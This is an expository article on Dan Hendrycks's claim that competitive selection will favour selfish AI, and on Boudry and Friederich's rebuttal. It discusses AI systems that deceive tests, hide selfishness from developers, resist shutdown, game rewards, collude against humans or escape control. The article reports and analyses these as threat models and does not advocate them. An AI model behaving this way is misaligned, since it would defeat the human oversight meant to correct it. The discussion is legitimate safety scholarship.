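# Reducing Competitive Selection Pressure on AI: Safety Research, Limits on AI Rights, and Coordination Between Developers and States

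## How competition selects among AI systems and their developers

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work which used to need human judgement, such as writing software, answering customers or analysing intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable systems of their time, compete for customers, money and staff, and the states behind them compete for wealth and military strength. As they compete, people keep some AI systems and drop others, and engineers build new systems from what worked in the old ones, so later systems will resemble the successful ones more than the failures.

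Some researchers think this process works like natural selection and could end badly. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition among companies and militaries will spread AI systems that deceive people, gather power and resist shutdown, even if hardly anyone intends to build them. Selection pressure is anything that makes AI systems with some traits spread more than systems with others. Fitness is how much people or other AI systems copy, imitate or build upon a system, relative to its rivals. A fitter system isn't necessarily a better one. For example, a chatbot that keeps its users by flattering them may be fitter than one that tells them the truth.

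### The conditions for natural selection

Darwin wrote about organisms, but his argument needs little biology. *The Units of Selection* (1970), by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, reduces it to three principles: individuals in a population differ from one another, some kinds of individual survive and reproduce at higher rates than others, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. The population evolves as long as all three hold.

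Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and he included cultural as well as genetic inheritance. He also did not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Similarly, in a booming AI market with room for everyone to grow, the systems that spread faster still make up a growing share of the total.

Hendrycks uses a later version of these conditions, which he calls variation, retention and differential fitness. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) collected counterexamples to the standard formulations, including Lewontin's. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, and height is heritable, then height evolves even if tallness brings no advantage in the next generation. Evolution by natural selection therefore requires the trait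 to be heritable, but not fitness itself.

Godfrey-Smith's other clarifications remove some objections to applying the idea of selection to AI. Variation need not be random, so changes that engineers make on purpose still count. Offspring need not be faithful copies, as long as parent and offspring are more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. Biologists' theory makes no important distinction between natural and artificial selection, so the process still counts as selection when a person does the choosing. Whether people can keep the results tame, as breeders did with domesticated animals, is a separate dispute.

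### How AI development meets the conditions

Of the conditions for selection, variation is the easiest to show. Developers train their systems with different data and methods, and customers then adapt them to their own work. A military and an advertising agency, for example, want different agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

Retention often happens through fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model a little further on new examples. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. One modest family starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen of these were made directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and the rest by quantization, which stores a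 model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Only two of the eighteen had derivatives of their own.

Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family had more in common than random pairs, as the retention condition requires. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which is unusual for asexual reproduction. This would make sense if many developers altered the same parent in the same direction, and the data show such trends: licences became more permissive, and support for many languages gave way to English only. The study compared tags and documentation, so its "genes" are descriptions of models rather than their behaviour. *LLM DNA* (2025) comes closer to behaviour. It grouped language models by how they function, without using release dates, and largely recovered their real history, including the descent of Llama 3 from Llama 2. Neither study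 establishes whether related models also share a tendency to deceive.

Selection can act on AI systems even when one model doesn't descend directly from another. A company that trains a model from scratch still reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Rivals also imitate each other's products, so a successful design can spread between companies. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft, which abandoned Internet Explorer for Edge, a browser that runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

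Retention can also happen very fast. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites the roughly 10,000 AI agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Over about 88 hours, the agents tried different approaches, shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. In another system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents modify their own code, evaluate the variants and keep the successful changes for later generations.

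AI systems show differential fitness, in that some spread more than others. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that humans will at first decide which lineages grow, because they allocate the computing resources. Their choices can reward accuracy or a low price, but they can also reward systems that merely seem useful or are awkward to remove. Hendrycks notes that operators are more likely to switch off a system that is simple to switch off than one that daily operations depend on.

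### Selfishness without motives

Behaviour is "selfish", in the technical sense used here, if it spreads a system's own information (its code, its design, its habits) at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that biologists likewise call an act altruistic because of its consequences for reproduction, and that some of the best examples come from insects that presumably have no conscious thoughts. Selfish behaviour doesn't require conscious intent either. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, spreads without malice by making an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host.

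Hendrycks's examples of "selfish" AI range from a system that feigns good behaviour until it is powerful to one that leaves someone unemployed by automating their job, without having any notion of what a human is. Because the category includes ordinary labour-saving software as well as deliberate treachery, evidence that competition favours selfish AI would not be enough to show that it favours dangerous AI. A selfish agent might also give resources to similar agents, or even sacrifice itself for them, if that spreads its information further, so selfishness in this sense does not always mean self-preservation or hoarding power.

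### Systems, companies and states

AI systems compete for use, companies for business, and states for economic and military advantage. Pressure can pass down from states to companies to AI systems. A government that fears falling behind a foreign rival may press its companies to move faster, or hold off on regulating them. A company in a hurry may cut its testing short and release whichever candidate model scores best on the remaining tests. Pressure can also move upwards, as when a more capable system wins sales for its company, rivals copy it, and foreign governments start to worry.

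Hendrycks uses a hypothetical to show how competition can favor AI agents that are willing to break the law. Companies tell their agents never to break the law, until a less scrupulous company changes the instruction to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agents now have options that the others lack. The agents may seldom use these options, but they do better when cheating is profitable, and competitors lose ground unless they loosen their own instructions. This assumes that the fines and lost customers cost less than the cheating earns.

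Selection at different levels might not favour the same traits, and selection at one level could then oppose selection at another. Lewontin describes such a case in the mould *Aspergillus*. Within the organism, a mutant particle multiplies faster than the normal one. But an organism left with only the mutant kind dies, so selection among organisms favours the normal particle, and the two kinds persist together. An AI agent that cuts legal corners could likewise spread quickly through a company's departments and then bankrupt the company through lawsuits. How strongly selection pressure passes between levels has to be determined case by case, and Hendrycks offers mostly argument and invented scenarios on this question.

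Competition can produce this result even if nobody wants it. In a collective action problem, each party does what is best for itself, given what the others are doing, and everyone ends up worse off than if all had held back. Overfishing is the standard example. Every fisher would like the fish to survive, but a boat that holds back loses its catch without saving them, so all the boats keep fishing until the stock collapses. AI companies face the same problem with public safety, since each could spend another three months on testing, but its rivals would release their products in the meantime. Hendrycks gives a more extreme example with made-up odds, in which military leaders who expect certain defeat unless they hand more control to AI weapons may accept a 10% chance of losing control of those weapons. These leaders understand the danger, which distinguishes the problem from blind selection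 and leaves room for an agreement, if the parties can find one that each has reason to keep.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who had taken up evolutionary theory, published an equation that makes the idea of selection exact. In words: the change in a population's average trait equals the covariance between fitness and the trait, plus the average change between parents and their offspring, weighted by the parents' fitness. In symbols:

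Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an individual's trait value and z̄ is the population's average. Relative fitness, w, is an individual's contribution to the next generation divided by the average contribution, so it averages 1. Δz is the difference in trait value between a parent and its offspring, and E is an average over the parents. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The first term is the part of the change due to selection, and the second is the part due to transmission.

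*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the equation in a few steps. Each parent contributes to the next generation in proportion to its fitness, w, so the offspring's average trait is E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the parents' average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Because w averages 1, the first two terms equal the covariance of w and z.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 90% of a population of AI agents have strict constraints and a fitness of 1.0, while the other 10% have loose constraints and a fitness of 1.2. This means that people make twelve copies of a loose agent for every ten copies of a strict one. Let z be 1 for a loose agent and 0 for a strict one, so that the average of z is the share of loose agents.

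The strict agents contribute 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90 to the next generation and the loose ones contribute 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12, for a total of 1.02. The loose share is then 0.12/1.02, or 11.8%. The covariance gives the same answer. A loose agent's relative fitness is 1.2/1.02, about 1.176, so E(wz) is 0.1 × 1.176 = 0.1176. Subtracting E(w) × E(z), which is 1 × 0.1, gives a covariance of 0.0176, which is the rise from 10% to 11.8%. The copies keep their parents' constraints, so the transmission term is zero. *The Price Equation Program* notes that the covariance is the whole change in that case.

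A rise of 1.8 percentage points is small, but it compounds. The odds of loose to strict agents begin at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of 1.2 each generation, so the loose share is 49.8% after 12 generations and 81% after 20. If only one agent in a thousand starts out loose, the same advantage takes 38 generations to bring the loose share to half. Lo and Zhao prove more generally that adaptation by selection alone can take arbitrarily long when the best-adapted individuals are rare at first. They also show that the delay no longer depends on this rarity once individuals can learn and pass on what they have learned, which AI systems can do.

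The transmission term can also work in the other direction. If developers retrain 15% of the loose agents' successors to be strict, the second term becomes −0.15 × 0.1176, or −0.0176. This cancels the first term, so the loose share stays at 10%. Retraining more than one in six every generation would eventually eliminate the loose agents, as long as their advantage didn't grow.

The equation does not determine which traits are fit. It would hold equally well if the loose agents had a fitness of 0.8 instead of 1.2, in which case they would dwindle. Gardner stresses that it is an identity and not a prediction. He recalls critics who compared it to the footballer's joke that a team wins "by scoring more goals than the other team", and replies that this answer is useful to someone who does not yet know the aim of the game. That seems right, but the dispute about AI still depends on the fitness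 values, which have to come from evidence.

The numbers may also change with circumstances. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models agents that must choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. Suppose that completing the task pays off in 80% of generations and observing the rule in the other 20%. If every copy in a lineage puts the task first, the lineage dies out the first time that conduct pays. If every copy puts conduct first, it dies out too. Lo and Zhao work out the best mixture in the same framework. When the task pays off with probability p, and a fraction f of the copies choose it, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

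log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

where m is the number of offspring that a successful copy leaves. This is greatest when f equals p, so here the fittest lineage has 80% of its copies putting the task first and 20% putting the rule first. The model is severe, since every copy that chooses wrongly leaves no offspring at all, and few real products vanish that completely. Still, it shows that selection can preserve some good conduct, though only about as much as circumstances pay for.

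Hendrycks ended his 2023 paper with three remedies. He called for supporting AI safety research, which could help shape the population of AI agents and remove unsafe ones. He advised against giving AI systems rights, meaning legal protections or powers of their own, for the next several decades, because such rights would limit people's influence over which systems spread. He urged companies and states to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to end the competitive pressure.

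## The case for ending competitive pressure

Hendrycks wants companies and states to end the competitive pressure on AI development. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, so that which systems spread depends more on competition than on anyone's intentions. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. A careful developer can't prevent this by making its own agents altruistic, because other developers will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

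The premises also reinforce each other. Selfish agents are more likely to take control away from people, and as people lose control, natural selection can act more freely on later agents.

Hendrycks has stated the claim with varying confidence. He wrote in the 2023 paper that natural selection "may be a dominant force", and in his lecture slides that it "will dominate". In his 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, he calls selfish and undesirable AI behaviour the "default outcome", which allows that people could change it.

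He describes a gradual process. His 2023 TIME essay, *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, begins with a chief executive who gives an AI assistant small jobs such as drafting emails, and "promotes" it as it becomes better at them than the employees. In the longer version of the story, managers stop checking the work after months without a mistake, then give their agents broad goals, bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Each step makes sense for a company whose rivals are doing the same.

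### How competition narrows people's choices

Hendrycks argues that competition shapes most of the choices people make when building AI systems, so they can't simply decline to build selfish ones. A company picks the agent that keeps it in business, which may not be the agent its engineers would pick if they had no rivals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) goes further, claiming that humans have only "nominal influence" over AI selection. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, questions how far natural selection can explain AI development.

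The *Overview* illustrates this influence with the history of two companies. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no need to earn a return. In 2019 it adopted a "capped-profit" structure because it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees later left and founded Anthropic, which was supposed to focus more on safety, but Anthropic also came to believe that it had to sell products. In the textbook, Hendrycks points out that the researchers changed course because they expected to fall behind otherwise, and that no company had to fail for this to happen.

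That makes the pressure act faster than natural selection, where the losers have to die out. But it also makes the pressure depend on what people believe about their rivals, and an agreement they trusted could change those beliefs.

Hendrycks sees the same pressure in the history of AI technology. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned several games by playing against itself, and nobody could inspect its reasoning in the same way. Large language models, trained on text, then picked up abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. At each stage developers gained performance and lost some understanding of their systems. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but a single company without rivals might well have done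 the same.

### What makes selection strong

Since AI development meets the conditions for natural selection, Hendrycks thinks the remaining question is how strong the selection will be. That depends on how hard the agents and their makers compete, how much the agents vary and how quickly they adapt. Anyone who expects selection to be negligible has to argue that all three will stay low.

Competition matters because it removes slack. In the textbook's example, birds with almost any beak survive when food is plentiful, but only those with the most efficient beaks survive when it is scarce. Similarly, a company with comfortable profits can afford an agent that refuses a lucrative but shady deal, while a company close to bankruptcy may not.

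On variation, Hendrycks cites a theorem by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher, which relates it to the speed of adaptation. The Price equation gives a simple version. If the trait z is relative fitness, the selection term Cov(w, z) becomes Cov(w, w), which is the variance of fitness. In the earlier example, 10% of the agents had loose constraints and a fitness of 1.2, and the rest had a fitness of 1.0. Selection raises that population's average fitness by about 0.0035 in one generation. If half the agents have loose constraints, the variance is larger and the rise is about 0.0091, over two and a half times as much.

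Selection acts once per generation, so shorter generations speed it up. In the same example, the loose agents needed 12 generations to grow from a tenth of the population to about half. That would take 12 years if companies replaced their agents every year, and less than three months if they replaced them every week. Hendrycks expects AI generations to become much shorter than a week once agents can modify their own code.

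If people copied honest agents the most, strong selection would spread honesty just as quickly, so the argument also needs the premise about selfishness.

### Why selection tends towards selfishness

Hendrycks takes his main support for that premise from biology. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A lion with a gene for kindness to all cubs would have fewer cubs of his own, so the gene would soon disappear. A population of altruists may do well as a whole, but a selfish newcomer can exploit them by taking their help without returning it, and will then leave more offspring than they do. General altruism is therefore not evolutionarily stable, meaning that it doesn't last once such newcomers appear.

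In the textbook, Hendrycks restates this from an "information's eye view", which generalises Richard Dawkins's idea that selection ultimately favours genes rather than organisms. On this view, even a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is selfish, because her sisters and queen carry much of the same genetic information. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a page on the textbook's website, concludes that selection at this level will tend to produce selfish behaviour, since it has nothing comparable to altruism between relatives.

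Put this way, the premise is safe only because it is nearly true by definition. Information that spreads well is information that is good at spreading, and this would be equally true in a world where AI systems spread by treating people well. The argument that AI endangers humans therefore depends on a further claim, that AI systems will eventually spread better without humans than with them.

### Why cooperation might leave humans out

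Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms behind cooperation in nature won't protect humans from advanced AI, and that some of them could unite AIs against humans. He acknowledges that such cooperation is common. For example, vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed that night, and people in every society help strangers.

Direct reciprocity is the exchange of favours between individuals who expect to meet again. In the standard model, it can sustain cooperation if the chance of another meeting is greater than the cost of a favour divided by its benefit. If a favour costs 1 and is worth 4 to the recipient, a chance above 25% is enough. If it is worth less than it costs, direct reciprocity can't sustain cooperation, however many times the two meet. Hendrycks expects human favours to AIs to eventually be worth less than they cost. He notes that computer chips run about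 a million times faster than neurons, and that a mind with that advantage would have the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second of ours. Chip speed is a poor measure of how fast an AI system thinks, but the argument depends only on AIs becoming so capable that human help is worth less than the trouble of arranging it. He expects trade between humans and AIs to become pointless in the same way.

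Indirect reciprocity works through reputation. Third parties are more willing to help individuals who are known for helping others. For this to protect humans, an AI that mistreated people would have to lose something it valued, such as the cooperation of other AIs, but those AIs might not care about the mistreatment. Hendrycks adds in the textbook that an AI could cultivate a ruthless reputation to frighten others into cooperating.

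Kin selection favours help to relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. According to the usual formula, Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when

rb > c

where r is the relatedness of the two individuals, b is the benefit to the one who receives help and c is the cost to the helper. (The 2023 paper has this inequality the wrong way round.) Full siblings have an r of one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Hendrycks puts the relatedness of humans and AIs close to zero, in which case hardly any benefit would be large enough. AIs would be far more similar to one another, so kin selection should make them nepotistic.

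Language models learn from human writing and so carry a great deal of human information, which is a fair argument against an r of zero if information of any kind counts. But this gives humans little protection, since an AI that already holds the information can pass it on without keeping any humans alive.

Group selection can favour cooperation when groups compete. Darwin thought that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. However, for group selection to favour AIs that cooperate with humans, mixed groups of humans and AIs would have to outperform groups of AIs alone, and Hendrycks expects the humans to slow the mixed groups down. Group selection also makes groups harsher towards outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their troop but attack other troops without mercy.

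All of these arguments concern a time when AIs can do nearly everything better than people. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity makes sense before then, while humans still have plenty to offer. He argues for acting early because people can still set the terms during this period.

### Whether wiser AIs would be kinder

AIs might also become more moral as they become more intelligent. The philosopher Peter Singer has described how people gradually extended their moral concern from family and tribe to other nations and races, and one might hope that AIs would continue the trend. Hendrycks replies that this hope depends on three premises:

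- Moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which are true.
- The true moral claims are good for humans if AIs apply them.
- AIs that know about morality will act on it, rather than on other considerations.

Any of these premises might be true, but he thinks it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on all of them. For example, if each of the three premises had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be 0.7³, or about 34%.

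Existing moral theories illustrate why he doubts that true morality would be good for humans. A utilitarian AI, which tries to maximise the total pleasure of all sentient beings, might conclude that humans take up too much space and energy and replace them with digital minds. A Kantian AI, which treats reasoning beings as ends in themselves, would refuse to kill people or lie to them, but might do nothing for their welfare. John Rawls asked people to design a society without knowing what place they would have in it, which should lead them to protect the worst off. AIs that tried this might not consider that they could turn out to be human, just as people rarely consider that they could turn out to be cows. These brief examples show that an AI could be moral without being safe for humans, but not that a moral AI would probably harm anyone.

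### Fitness convergence

Selection could also change what AIs care about. Suppose some agents can edit their own values. An agent that values beauty or friendship will spend some effort on them, which puts it at a disadvantage against agents that value only their own spread. If competition is strong enough, the agents with that single goal take over. Hendrycks calls this fitness convergence, because the values of competitive AIs converge on fitness itself.

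Earlier writers on AI risk worried about instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek power and self-preservation as means to those goals. Under fitness convergence, the final goals become alike too. This also makes Hendrycks sceptical of the thought experiment in which an AI takes over the world to make as many paperclips as possible, since an agent with such a senseless obsession would do badly among rivals that didn't share it.

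The prediction is even more speculative than the rest of the argument. An agent that cares about beauty has a reason not to edit that value away, and it could compete as hard as anyone now to enjoy beauty later. Fitness convergence therefore requires prolonged competition that leaves nobody secure enough to relax.

Hendrycks argues, against people who welcome AIs as humanity's successors, that unchecked evolution would be bad for the successors too. One such person is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has said that humans will not remain the crown of creation, and that this is okay. In nature, arms races between claws and shells, or toxins and resistance to them, cause suffering and use up resources, and often leave neither side better off than its ancestors. AIs could likewise be stuck in perpetual conflict, even if all of them preferred peace. Hendrycks adds that even for someone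 who hopes AIs will settle the universe, delay would lose at most a few galaxies a year, which is tiny compared with the risk of ruining the whole future by rushing.

### A layered defence

Hendrycks doesn't think any single safety measure can hold back this pressure, so he proposes several at once. He borrows the "Swiss cheese model" from accident prevention, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes, and stacked slices cover each other's holes if the holes are in different places. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 10% of dangerous systems. If the misses are independent, only one dangerous system in a thousand gets through all three. But if all three safeguards miss the same systems, 10% still get through. Systems that deliberately hide their behaviour could cause this kind of shared failure.

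His layers are training objectives, constraints inside the AI, and institutions around it. A training objective rewards some behaviours and penalises others. The AI may find a way to earn the reward without doing what its designers wanted. In a boat-racing game, an AI agent learned to circle the same three targets for points. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the course, but still outscored agents that raced properly.

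An objective can also reflect one narrow set of values. To address this, Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament", a simulated debate in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. If utilitarianism got 40% of the seats and Kantian ethics and virtue ethics got 30% each, the delegates would have to bargain. The utilitarians might agree not to replace humans if the Kantians agreed to make humans as happy as possible.

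Better objectives still can't remove all deception, since they reward whatever passes the test. Volkswagen, for example, fitted its cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests. Similarly, human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations, but the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that it survives because aggressive people usually restrain themselves when they might get caught. An AI that could recognise a test might do the same, in which case testing would remove only the less skilful deceivers.

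This is why Hendrycks also wants safeguards inside the AI. One is an artificial conscience, a separate module that checks an agent's planned actions and blocks the immoral ones, even when no one is watching. Others are tools that let researchers or other AIs inspect a system's inner workings for signs of deception. A system that can only state what it believes would help too, but Hendrycks warns that selection could favour AIs that deceive themselves. In one survey, 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field, and most of those who were wrong presumably believed it. An AI could likewise believe, and honestly report, that a dangerous plan was safe.

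Even if every AI had good objectives and a reliable conscience, they could still produce bad results together. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that a neighbourhood can become highly segregated even though all its residents would be happy with some diversity. Hendrycks therefore also proposes institutions, including government regulation. His model is aviation, where the US regulator approves new aircraft before they enter service and deaths in commercial flights fell by 95% over 20 years. Most aviation rules were written after crashes, but he wants the rules for AI to be in place before disasters happen.

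### The AI Leviathan

The most unusual institution Hendrycks proposes consists partly of AIs. In many animal groups, the strongest male dominates the others. Human groups often prevent this by banding together against a would-be tyrant, an arrangement Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy. Hendrycks suggests AIs, with help from humans, could band together in the same way against any AI that tries to seize power or exploit the others. He calls this an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace.

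The psychologist Steven Pinker's "Pacifist's dilemma", which Hendrycks uses in the textbook, shows how a Leviathan changes incentives. Two parties each choose between peace and aggression. In Pinker's numbers, peace is worth 5 to each, a victory over a peaceful opponent is worth 10, defeat costs 100 and a war costs each side 50. Without a Leviathan, aggression pays whatever the other side does, since 10 is better than 5 and losing 50 is better than losing 100. Now a Leviathan fines the victor 15 and each side in a war 200. Victory becomes worth −5 and war −250, so peace is the better choice in both cases. (The textbook's table for the case without a Leviathan adds a profit of 100 to peace. At that value, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent in the first place.)

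The fines only work if somebody can collect them. Hendrycks admits that a Leviathan, a group of AIs that cooperate against defectors, becomes useless if one AI is stronger than all the others combined, and that power often concentrates at the top. It might also be hard to disable a robust AI that had broken the rules. The worst possibility is that the AIs in the Leviathan cooperate against humans instead. Hendrycks still thinks a group of AIs with differing goals would plausibly be less risky than a single powerful one.

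The danger of collusion is especially awkward for him because he has just argued that reciprocity, kinship and group loyalty would draw AIs towards one another and away from humans. He responds that the Leviathan should depend on people. For instance, developers could design AIs that need human wellbeing to function properly. But he expects AIs to evolve past such a requirement eventually, so a Leviathan may only delay the problem. This is one reason to reduce competitive pressure as well as build defences against it.

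### Why good intentions are not enough

The other reason is that competition can make people accept the danger knowingly. In the previous section's war example, military leaders accept a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons because they expect certain defeat unless they give the weapons more autonomy. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same numbers, but put the chance of defeat at 99%.

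Suppose that autonomy would win the war unless it led to a loss of control. A leader who weighs the expected losses will then accept that risk unless losing control is more than ten times as bad as defeat. For humanity it surely is, since it could mean extinction, but leaders who believe that defeat would destroy their nation may not see a tenfold difference.

Suppose that both sides reason this way, and that each runs an independent 10% risk of losing control. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. A well-intentioned leader who holds back alone reduces this to 10% but loses the war. Only joint restraint removes the risk and spares both sides from having to choose between risking a loss of control and losing the war. An agreement that each side could trust would therefore help more than having more conscientious leaders.

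The example depends heavily on the assumption that AI weapons are decisive. If autonomy only lowered the chance of defeat from 60% to 50%, the same 10% risk would be worth taking only if a leader thought losing control was no worse than losing the war. The pressure is therefore stronger when people expect a larger advantage from taking the risk.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover would most likely come from a failure to coordinate and stop AI races. Their proposals for preventing these races include safety regulation, human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and agreements between states. They also suggest that the public may eventually have to control general-purpose AI directly, perhaps through a joint international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. Their proposals for preventing races do not include withholding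 rights from AI systems, one of the three remedies in the 2023 paper.

In the textbook, Hendrycks keeps both premises but is a little more hopeful about cooperation. He writes that reciprocity, kin selection and group selection could each promote it in some cases, though none guarantees it. He also relies more on treaties and laws that reward restraint and punish defection, but acknowledges that corruption and free riding can undermine them. In a separate 2025 proposal, he turned to deterrence, in which states would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI.

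## The case that humans still decide which AI systems spread

Hendrycks's case depends on competition determining which AI systems spread, whatever people want. In a 2025 reply in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich say that people still decide. They grant that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. But people choose which systems to build, release and withdraw, and Boudry and Friederich argue that this kind of selection need not produce selfish systems, even in a ruthless market.

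They accept Hendrycks's claim that AI is evolving now, but argue that there are very different kinds of evolution. Their argument therefore differs from an older one, made by the AI researcher Yann LeCun among others and disputed by Hendrycks, that AI will have no urge to dominate because it never evolved. They leave aside instrumental convergence, so even if they are right about evolution, AI could still seek power as a means to other goals.

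### Darwinian spaces

Godfrey-Smith, the philosopher who refined Lewontin's conditions, suggested in a 2009 book that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. He placed every evolving population in a "Darwinian space". One dimension is how faithfully offspring copy their parents. Another is how smoothly fitness changes as a trait changes, and a third is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Typical wild animals are near the corner where all three are high. Empires are farther from it, because they grow at each other's expense without anything like offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal cases, since they spread without mutating.

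Boudry and Friederich think AI development is some way from that corner. Companies borrow from each other, so an AI system can inherit features from many systems besides its direct predecessor. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once, while evolution in the wild mostly works through small changes. And engineers have some idea what a change will do before they try it, much as aircraft designers can rely on aerodynamics as well as trial and error.

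Borrowing between AI lineages and leaps in their design don't offer much comfort. Bacteria also swap genes across lineages, which is one reason antibiotic resistance spreads so fast. A useful trick, honest or not, spreads faster if rivals can copy it. Boudry and Friederich put most weight on direction, especially on who does the selecting. Even if all variation were random, people who wanted docile systems could keep the docile ones.

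### Dogs and wolves

Darwin introduced natural selection in *On the Origin of Species* by first describing how people breed animals and plants. Boudry and Friederich use the same comparison to show how much the breeder matters. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. Dogs do qualify, and many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing. Dog breeding still meets all of Lewontin's conditions, but the covariance between aggression and fitness in the Price equation is negative.

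Boudry and Friederich's main objection to Hendrycks is that he switches between two meanings of natural selection partway through his argument. He shows that AI systems undergo natural selection by using a minimal definition, which covers bred animals such as poodles as well as wild ones such as wolves. He then predicts selfish AI from the behaviour of lions, cuckoos and parasites, which evolved under blind selection, where nobody chooses. Boudry and Friederich don't mind whether breeding is called a form of natural selection, as long as the meaning stays the same throughout the argument.

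Hendrycks could reply that he uses "selfish" in a technical sense that requires no motives. But the genes of cocker spaniels are selfish in much the same sense, because the floppy ears and fluffy fur they produce lead breeders to propagate them. Boudry and Friederich find this language misleading when a person does the selecting, because the breeder's taste already explains why the dogs have these traits.

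By this test, today's AI systems are domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and letting them compete in the wild. Customers and regulators mostly want helpful systems. In a blog post about the article, Boudry points out that companies rush to update a chatbot that encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his wife.

Domestication does not guarantee safety. Breeders deliberately made some fighting dogs vicious, and an army could select AI systems for lethality in the same way. Domestication also has not removed every trait that breeders dislike. After thousands of years, dogs still bite and cattle still kick when distressed, which Boudry attributes to their wild ancestry. AI systems have no wild ancestors, but language models learned from the writing of people, who do have wild ancestors.

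### Breeders under pressure

Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix to his 2023 paper. He argues that people under competition select whatever keeps them competitive, so he sees no useful difference between their choices and natural selection. By this standard, nearly all industrial AI development is already natural selection. He adds that people may try to select against selfishness too late. Once they depend on an agent, removing it could be as hard as shutting down the internet to rebuild it with better security.

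This is a good reply to anyone who thinks breeders choose freely, but it doesn't restore the link to lions and cuckoos. A dog breeder who has to sell puppies to families also faces competitive pressure, and breeds gentler dogs because of it. The effect of competition depends on what customers reward, which depends on what they can see. A family finds out within weeks whether a puppy bites. A company may take years to find out that an agent has been doctoring its accounts, and may then be reluctant to give up the profits. In the earlier example, enough retraining in every generation stopped the agents with loose constraints from spreading. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to make such corrections, while Hendrycks expects them to miss the problem or let it pass.

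An agent might also understand how people select it and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an agent must already be selfish, so this can't explain where the selfishness came from. For selection to explain it, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers responding effectively, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. But selection can spread a trait it didn't create. If flawed training made a few agents deceptive, and those agents did better on tests, developers could multiply them without knowing they were deceptive.

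States create a similar problem. Boudry argues that even hostile governments have no use for AI that pursues its own aims, since they may want killer robots but not ones that kill their makers. Governments surely don't want such AI, but the military leaders in Hendrycks's example didn't want to lose control of their weapons either, and they took the risk anyway.

### Aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich look at the history of two other dangerous technologies and find that competition did not wear away safety. One is aviation. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, which Boudry and Friederich credit to better engineering, national and international regulation, and passengers who care about safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, Scotland, revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

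Nuclear power took a similar course. It became one of the safest sources of energy, measured by deaths per unit of energy, including those from accidents and waste. Early critics had predicted that rival operators would cut corners to build cheap reactors quickly. Some analysts now think the safety rules are excessive and have held back a clean technology. Critics also feared that civilian reactors would spread nuclear weapons. Some early programmes did support weapons projects, but governments have also offered help with civilian reactors to persuade other states not to build weapons.

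These cases refute the claim that competition always erodes safety. They don't show that competition produces safety by itself, and Boudry and Friederich don't claim it does. Their conclusion applies where consumers want safety, regulation is strict and companies are liable for the harm they cause. Hendrycks also cites aviation, as a model for regulating AI, so the two sides agree on more than it might seem.

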